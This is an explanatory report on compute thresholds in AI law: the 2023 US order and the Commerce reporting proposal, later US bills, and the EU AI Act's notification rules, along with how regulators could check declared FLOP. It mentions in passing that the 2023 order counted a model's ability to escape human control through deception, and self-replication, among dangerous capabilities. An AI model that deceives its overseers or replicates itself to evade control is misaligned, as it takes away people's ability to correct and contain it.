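# Duties to report large AI training runs, and how declared training compute can be checked

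## What training compute is and why laws ask about it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by twenty-five zeros), and since 2023 lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have attached legal duties to totals of that size. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the American rules. A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify a regulator or publish documents about the model, depending on the law.

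People outside the company seldom know the total. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, listed 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, but it rated only nine of those estimates as high-precision. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25 FLOP, though Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above it. When a developer had published too little, Epoch AI often estimated compute from the model's scores on standard tests. On models whose true compute it knew, this method missed by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors that large are tolerable in a survey of the field but not when deciding whether a company must notify a regulator, so the laws start from the developer's own figure, which the regulator then has to check.

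### How developers train a model

A language model is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and feeds them to the model in batches. The model predicts the next token at each position, and the training software compares the predictions with the real text and condenses the error into one number, the loss. The software then works backwards through the formula to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This sequence is one step, and a training run consists of a great many steps. The loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

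The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the parameters, so that a crash loses some hours of work rather than the whole run. Each step in a run takes about the same number of operations, because the developer usually fixes the model and batch sizes beforehand. Someone who knows the number of parameters and tokens can therefore calculate the total number of operations fairly closely, even before the run begins.

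The process described so far is called pretraining. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

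In 2024, post-training added little to the total compute used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They advised regulators to count only pretraining. The EU AI Act's drafters preferred a wider count that includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from using more compute when the model is run, and that models that reason step by step also need more resources in training. Which stages belong in the total therefore matters more now than it did in 2024.

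### Operations, GPU-hours and utilisation

FLOP is a number of operations, and people often confuse it with FLOP per second, which is a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^25 operations would need about 53,000 such chips running at top speed for a week.

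The H100, the chip that followed it, is a convenient reference because its peak speed is close to a round number. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists 2,000 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a mode that skips multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the peak is half that, about 10^15 a second. One H100 used for one hour, a GPU-hour, therefore supplies at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 317 years on a single chip, and 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million GPU-hours, or 3,200 years.

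No real run keeps its chips at peak speed. They idle while data moves between memory and processor or from one chip to another, and while engineers restart a crashed job. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. The table shows figures for 40% utilisation, chosen only for illustration, and for the theoretical maximum.

| H100 chips | 10^25 FLOP at peak | 10^25 FLOP at 40% | 10^26 FLOP at peak | 10^26 FLOP at 40% |
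|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 116 days | 289 days | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 29 days | 116 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 1.2 days | 2.9 days | 12 days | 29 days |

Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both are above the European threshold and well below the American one. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, which would take 100,000 H100s about four and a half months at 40% utilisation.

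The supply of chips has since grown greatly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, at the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If all of them could work on one job at 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^26 operations in a day and a half.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A lawmaker who wants to single out the most capable models needs a measure that a company can apply early and a court can understand. Heim and Koessler made the fullest case that compute was the best measure available in 2024. Much of their argument is about timing. Test scores exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for chips. A government can therefore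 impose duties while a company is still building the model, such as a duty to protect it against theft.

Compute thresholds also exempt most small developers. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for 10^25 operations at about $7 million and for 10^26 at about $70 million. They assumed $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they called optimistic, and they left out staff and experiments. At 40% utilisation and the same hourly price, the figures rise to $12.5 million and $125 million. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one run. The exemption protects them less over time because the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

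The most important and most disputed reason laws ask about compute is that it has tended to rise with capability. Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws, and models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. This also makes compute hard to game as a measure. A company can tune a model to do well or badly on a particular test, but if it cuts compute and keeps the same methods, it gets a weaker model.

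Heim and Koessler added that outsiders could verify the training compute figure, because a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. They presented outside verification as an ideal to work towards. No standard method for measuring training compute existed when they wrote.

They therefore concluded that compute should serve only as a first filter, to pick out models for a closer look, and that test results and risk assessments should then determine what safety measures a developer must take. They compared this to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU is classed as "very large" and must assess its risks, though its size isn't treated as proof that it does harm.

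### The case against compute as a measure of risk

In a 2024 critique, Sara Hooker questioned whether compute is a sound proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler set out to answer her, but they partly agreed on the first point. They wrote that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude" proxy for risk. Koessler and her co-authors went further in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), arguing that compute is too far removed from risk to be the basis for deciding whether a dangerous activity may go ahead.

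Events since then have given the critics better evidence. Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI broke the pattern. GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model released in February 2025, disappointed many people, and Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. This is one analyst's view, but it illustrates how ranking models by compute can give a different order from ranking them by skill.

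A more general problem is that training compute does not include the computing power a model uses when it answers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord pointed out that a model trained below the threshold may match one above it if its user lets it compute for longer on each question. A threshold that took this into account would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. Ord thought the effect was limited, because a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual computing power probably could not make good use of most of it. Post-training can have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, enough to lift a model from just under a threshold to the level of models well over it. They expected the link between training compute and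 risk to weaken gradually, but Bengio and colleagues find that more computing power in initial training still improves models.

Two forecasts also support Hooker's worry about obsolescence. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The forecasts are not fully independent, since both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, which would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. However, a developer could not tell whether it had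 crossed this threshold without knowing the size of its competitors' runs.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed American cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and could favour rich laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (December 2026). He estimated that the leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the cutoff.

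The force of these objections depends on what happens to a developer above the threshold. A crude proxy would be indefensible if crossing the threshold meant a ban, but if it means registering with the government, the harm of catching too many companies is some extra paperwork, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). This seems a good answer to Sacks, at least while the duty stays light. It doesn't address Ord's point, because a dangerous model below the threshold never enters the register. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and asked lawmakers to make sure that they can later change the metric as well as the number.

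### Reporting, notifying and publishing

Laws that use a compute threshold impose different duties, which public discussion tends to conflate. The US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required companies to report planned and ongoing training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. Such a report is partly a forecast, because the developer may stop the run early or extend it, and the run's records are still incomplete when the regulator reads the report.

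Under the EU AI Act, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, notifies the European Commission that a model meets the 10^25 threshold. Somebody may later want to check the compute total behind that notification.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Like similar state laws, it relies mainly on documents that developers publish about their models and safety practices. Each developer judges for itself whether its model passes 10^26 operations. If it wrongly decides that the model falls short, it publishes nothing and looks the same as a company with no duty to publish.

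Training compute can trigger legal duties or serve as evidence of risk. When a law sets a threshold, the duties depend only on which side of it a model falls. Models trained with 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP may be equally capable, but EU law presumes a "systemic risk" only for the larger. Compute used as evidence is a matter of degree, and it can count even where no threshold exists. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of how risky a system is even under existing law.

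How precisely a compute figure must be checked depends on whether it is used as a legal trigger or as evidence of what a model can do. If the estimates for Grok-3 and GPT-4 were 2.2 times too high, which is the average error of Epoch AI's test-score method, Grok-3's corrected figure would be about 2.1 × 10^26, still above the American threshold. GPT-4's would be 0.95 × 10^25, below the threshold for the European presumption. Both original estimates would be more than double the true figures, which matters when they are used as evidence of what the models can do.

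## The 2023 US order: reporting a training run while it is under way

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, which can impose duties on private companies only if a statute authorizes them to. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models".

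"Dual-use" usually describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that learned from broad data, mostly without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and worked across many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

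Because the duty covered planned training, it needed a trigger that a company could calculate beforehand. The order told the Commerce Department to set and update the technical conditions that would make a model subject to reporting, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

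A threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. A thousand H100 chips at 40% utilisation would reach 10^23 operations in just under three days, for about $125,000 at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, so this threshold could apply to a well-funded university laboratory.

### What companies had to report

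A company above the threshold had to tell the government about any ongoing or planned training and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected it from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how it guarded them.

Finally, a company had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until the guidance appeared, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 didn't require companies to run any tests.

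Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. The interim definition covered machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26-operation run in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

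The thresholds for training runs and computing clusters do not match exactly. A company with 50,000 H100s, half the number needed to reach the cluster threshold, could still finish a 10^26-operation run in about 58 days at 40% utilisation. It would have to report the run but not the cluster. Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs.

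### The Defense Production Act

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. One provision allows him to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Congress included this power so that the government could study what American industry can produce. An earlier executive order had delegated these powers to the Commerce Department, which passed them to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for enforcing export controls.

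This basis affected how BIS justified its questions. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already relied on AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could build the most capable models and whether those models were safe enough for military use. Red-team results fitted this argument because an unreliable model could cause accidents and foreign adversaries might turn a capable one into a weapon. In its public announcement, BIS put more weight on general safety, including standards of reliability and resistance to cyberattack. The two purposes overlap a lot, but a safety regulator writing its own statute would probably not have started with the needs of arms manufacturers.

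On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later said the survey collected the information that section 4.2 called for, meaning training plans, protection of weights and test results. BIS still needed a standing rule because the survey was a one-off and the order required information "on an ongoing basis".

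### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and invited comments until 11 October. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the regulations that govern the bureau's industrial surveys.

The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the United States. The list did not include companies incorporated abroad, so a foreign subsidiary of an American developer might have fallen outside the rule if it did the training itself.

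A covered person had to notify BIS of any "applicable activity", which for models meant "conducting any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". BIS defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and included both pretraining and fine-tuning. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, even though chips often perform them as one instruction. Counting them as one can halve a total.

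The order's interim threshold applied to the total operations used to train a *model*, while the proposal's applied to a training *run*. If a developer spent 0.8 × 10^26 operations on pretraining and 0.4 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, its model would exceed the order's threshold, provided that both stages count. Under the proposal, the result depends on whether the two stages are one run or two, and BIS's definition of "training or training run" as "any process" could support either reading. The proposal's trigger also did not depend, as the order's had, on the kind of model being trained. A very large run for a weather model would have required a notification too, although the questions that followed were mostly about dual-use foundation models. BIS said it would deal with biological models in a separate survey.

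The proposal also changed the definition of a reportable cluster:

| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network speed | over 100 gigabits a second | over 300 gigabits a second |
| Location | one data centre | no such condition |
| Theoretical maximum | 10^20 operations a second | more than 10^20 operations a second |
| Sparsity | not mentioned | excluded |

Removing the single-site condition widened the definition, because a company could no longer avoid reporting a cluster by spreading it across neighbouring buildings. Excluding sparsity narrowed it, because reaching 10^20 operations a second takes 50,000 H100 chips at their advertised speed, which assumes sparsity, but 100,000 without it. Raising the required network speed also narrowed the definition, by exempting large collections of chips on slower links. Outside the order, a Senate bill in the previous U.S.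 Congress used the 10^20 figure to define a "covered data center".

#### Deadlines and the six-month look-ahead

Notifications were due by email four times a year, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each had to identify applicable activities planned for the following six months, so the April notification covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, with no deadline for doing so, and the company had 30 calendar days to answer. The company had 14 days to resubmit an answer that BIS found incomplete and 7 days to answer a request for clarification, though it could ask for more time to clarify.

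This works for a run that a company plans well in advance. A developer that intends to start on 1 July would notify BIS by 15 April, and if BIS sent its questions within a week, it would have the answers by late May, before training began. But suppose the developer decides on 20 April to start at once, on a cluster at the reporting threshold with 40% utilisation. The run would end around 19 May, and the next notification would not be due until 15 July. BIS evidently meant to cover such a run, because it wrote in the introduction to the proposal that companies would also report activities from the quarter just ended. But the paragraph that sets out the contents of a notification mentions only planned activities.

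A company that had notified BIS had to send, in each of the next seven quarters, either a new notification or a statement that it had nothing to report. It could stop after seven such statements in a row. A company that had never notified BIS had to send nothing, at least under the operative text. The introduction seems to describe a wider duty, under which every covered person would affirm each quarter that it had no applicable activities. That can't have been the intention, because it would have required a quarterly email from every citizen in the country.

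#### Penalties, confidentiality and burden

Section 702.7 contained no penalty of its own. The proposal lists "Penalties" among the subjects of the regulations that the section would have joined, so any sanction would presumably have come from those regulations or from the Defense Production Act. BIS noted that nobody could be punished for ignoring the survey if it lacked a valid control number from the White House budget office. The agency planned to use an existing number that already covered its industrial surveys.

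All answers would have been confidential, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. This protected trade secrets and made it easier for companies to be frank, but it also meant that researchers such as those at Epoch AI could not have compared a declaration with their own estimate.

BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the 10^26 line was above "all or virtually all models in use", so at first the rule would have applied mostly to future runs. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or roughly two months of one person's time. This is very little for a company whose chips for a single run would cost about $125 million to rent at the price used above.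 It also suggests that BIS did not expect to receive the full records of a training run, since nobody can assemble and explain them in 83 hours a quarter.

### What a report would have let the government check

The proposal required companies to answer questions, but not to submit or keep training logs, and it did not provide for inspections or outside audits. The government had the legal power to go further, since the order covered "information, reports, or records" and the Defense Production Act allows the inspection of records and premises. BIS could also have asked for logs in its follow-up questions, because its list of topics was expressly a minimum. But section 702.7 would have given companies no reason to preserve anything for a later check.

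The minimum topics follow the order closely: training activities and their security, possession and protection of weights, red-team results, and other information on safety or national security. They don't include training compute, so a company had to disclose that a run would exceed 10^26 operations, but unless BIS asked, it did not have to say by how much or how it had arrived at the figure. The topics also omit the location and computing power of clusters, although the order required companies to report both.

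Even so, the reports would have been useful. BIS would have known which companies were training at this scale, and roughly when. It could have compared one quarter's answers with the next and asked why a run that a company had announced in April was missing in July. It could also have used the cluster reports as a limited independent check on developers. A cluster at the reporting threshold supplies at most about 8 × 10^26 operations in a quarter, or about 3 × 10^26 at 40% utilisation, so BIS would have had good reason to question a company that had such a cluster but declared no runs. Asking would not have settled much by itself, because the chips could have spent the quarter answering users' requests, and nothing obliged the owner to report how it used them.

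BIS could not have confirmed a declared total from these reports alone. It also had no routine way to find a developer that put its run at 0.9 × 10^26 operations and did not report it, whether the developer had counted in good faith or chosen a method that kept the total below the threshold. This criticism would be too harsh if BIS planned to add inspections once it knew the industry better, but the proposal gives no sign of such a plan.

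### The end of the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). A further order, published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025), told White House advisers to review all agency actions under the revoked one. The Commerce Department appears not to have finalised or formally withdrawn its proposal (docket BIS-2024-0047). Because the proposal was meant to carry out section 4.2, it has had no practical effect since the revocation.

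In principle, a later president could order the same reports without new legislation, because the power to demand them came from the Defense Production Act, but that power lapses unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the four provisions that do not expire, and the information-gathering power is not one of them. In November 2025 Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026, several weeks after the previous deadline. The next deadline for most of its powers was 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Unless Congress has extended them again, a revived order would need a different legal basis.

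### Federal law in December 2026

No federal rule now requires a developer to report a training run. Federal AI policy under President Trump has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, and by October 2026 Congress had passed no AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The White House Accord of September 2026 is one of these voluntary pledges, so officials cannot use it to demand a report from a company that declines to send one.

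Unlike the 2023 order, the current executive order on advanced models, number 14409 of 2 June 2026, does not use training compute (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Nothing in the order may be read as creating compulsory licensing.

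Testing a model directly gives officials better evidence of danger than an operation count does, and Heim and Koessler would agree. But in their scheme, compute was used to identify the models that needed testing, whereas under the 2026 order a developer has to come forward first. Officials may therefore not learn of a model if its developer doesn't come forward, or if a company trains it and uses it only internally.

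Several bills in Congress would impose compulsory duties. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes one, introduced on 25 June, that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

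The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) returns to the 10^26 threshold. It removes the ambiguity in the Commerce proposal by counting the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model covered by this threshold. If it also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, it must register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

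This registration would not restore the 2023 reports. The company's statement lists its names, addresses, significant owners and contact persons, but no training runs, planned or finished, and no compute. The company has 90 days to register after it first qualifies, and a developer with a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a third of that time. The government would then learn more about the model from a public report at release and from summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models.

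The bill is stronger on access than the Commerce proposal. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year and give it the records, staff and systems it needs. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need continuous assessment by a body that the Commerce Department licenses. An auditor with that access could look at training logs, but its task would be to judge whether the developer follows its own safety framework. A developer that wrongly places all its models below 10^26 would never have to hire an auditor.

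The bill adds a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. To use that power on a model still in training, the Secretary would have to learn of the danger from an auditor, an incident report or a whistleblower, since the developer does not have to announce the run.

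Anthropic, which has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, has been circulating a draft bill. CNA's account of the draft mentions testing, transparency about the results and independent evaluation, but not a duty to report training runs. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats won majorities in the next Congress in the November elections. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety rules, but says the scope and timing are uncertain because a Republican president can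 veto them. Based on the firm's descriptions, none of the frontier safety bills it covers would bring back reports of individual training runs.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models. Its sponsors cite the California and New York statutes as examples of the kind of law they mean. For now those statutes remain in place, and the duties on American developers that pass 10^26 operations come from state law.

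## The EU AI Act: notifying a model and documenting its compute

The EU AI Act requires developers to give notification when a model passes 10^25 FLOP. Most developers of general-purpose models, including many far below that threshold, must also keep a technical file that states the compute, which the American order of 2023 did not require. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement.

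The rules apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. American developers must therefore give the Commission a compute figure that no US federal rule requires them to report.

The Act leaves many practical questions open, and the European Commission answered some of them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

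### Which models and companies the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's working test is whether the model's training used more than 10^23 FLOP and whether it can generate text, speech, images from text, or video from text. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and about what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

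The test can wrongly include or exclude a model, and the Commission allows for this. The rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, or a model that can only forecast the weather, whatever its size. They do cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market includes selling access through a programming interface, offering it for download, building it into a chatbot, or using it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. A model used only to speed up a company's own research would probably be exempt, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before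 they reach the market.

A developer can also state clearly that its model is not for the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would then have to give a compute figure for a model it did not train.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act adds stricter duties for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm in the EU that comes with the most advanced capabilities. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

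Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have these capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also place a model in this class by decision.

This presumption can stop matching the definition behind it, because the European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve, while the compute threshold stays fixed until amended. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models of 2023, but a model of similar ability and compute released today would not be.

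A mismatch can also arise below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and it matches the best models available. The model is in the systemic-risk class from the moment it has those capabilities, and its provider has all the duties that come with the class. However, on the Commission's reading, the provider doesn't have to notify anyone. Until the Commission adopts further criteria, notification is required only when a model passes the compute threshold or when another company makes a sufficiently large modification to a model already in the class.

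### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the rule as amended to July 2026. A provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model passes the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The two-week period starts on the next working day under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

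Developers usually know that a model will cross the threshold before it does so, because they budget their compute in advance. The Commission expects them to estimate the model's total compute before the main pretraining run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. If the estimate is lower, they must keep tracking actual and expected compute during training and after release, and notify if the total will cross the threshold.

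The European Commission counts compute by model, whereas the Commerce proposal counted it by run. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run, and whatever the same provider does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model. A developer that plans to use 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 0.4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a plan for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and should notify before it starts. If it had planned only the pretraining and decided on the reinforcement learning a year later, the two-week notification period would run from that later decision.

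A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation reaches 10^25 operations in about three days. A developer that makes its estimate just before training starts can therefore finish such a run before the two-week notification deadline. The law also does not require the developer to wait for a reply.

The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. For the Commission, this means in particular:

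- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of how the provider arrived at the estimate, including any approximations it made where precise information was missing.

An estimate given to two significant figures can look more exact than it is, because the Commission accepts a margin of error in the method. More importantly, notifications cover only models above the threshold. A developer that estimates its total at 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP sends no notification. Under the guidelines, it should monitor its compute but does not have to submit the estimate.

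### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects the provider to support this with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters and the training methods. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission then considers, among other things, how far the compute exceeds 10^25.

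A provider's duties continue while the European Commission considers its argument that a model should not count as a systemic-risk model. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the model counts as a systemic-risk model from the day it met the condition. A provider whose argument was accepted must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the decision turns out to have rested on incorrect information.

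The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe. In its view, the underlying risk remains, and the safeguards are part of how the provider must manage it. This seems right for a classification meant to decide who must manage risks. The American order of 2023 took the same approach in its definition of a dual-use model.

### Designation by the Commission

If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission may designate the model itself and fine the provider. On its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, it can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider that disagrees with this second kind of designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

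Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for judging equivalence. They include the model's size, its benchmark results, the number of its business users and its training compute, which the Commission may infer from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training. The Commission can therefore act on indirect evidence, much as Epoch AI does. An outside estimate could rarely settle a case close to the threshold, but it could justify a question to the provider.

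### When another company modifies the model

Companies often train an existing model further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come close to it.

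A modifier often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it cannot estimate the figure either, its cutoff for becoming a provider is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Not knowing the figure is therefore a disadvantage. Someone extending Llama 3.1 405B without an estimate of its compute would become a provider after using about a quarter as much compute as someone who relies on Epoch AI's estimate.

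If the modifier of a systemic-risk model meets the test, EU law presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission. But the modifier's technical file only needs to cover the modification.

The test leaves a gap just below 10^25. Suppose company A trains a model with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and company B, which knows that figure, adds 0.25 × 10^25. The finished model has been trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither company would notify. B used less than a third of A's compute, so it is not a provider under the indicative test, and A did no training beyond its original 0.8 × 10^25. The Commission could still find B's changes significant for other reasons, since its test is only a guide, or it could designate the model.

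### The technical file

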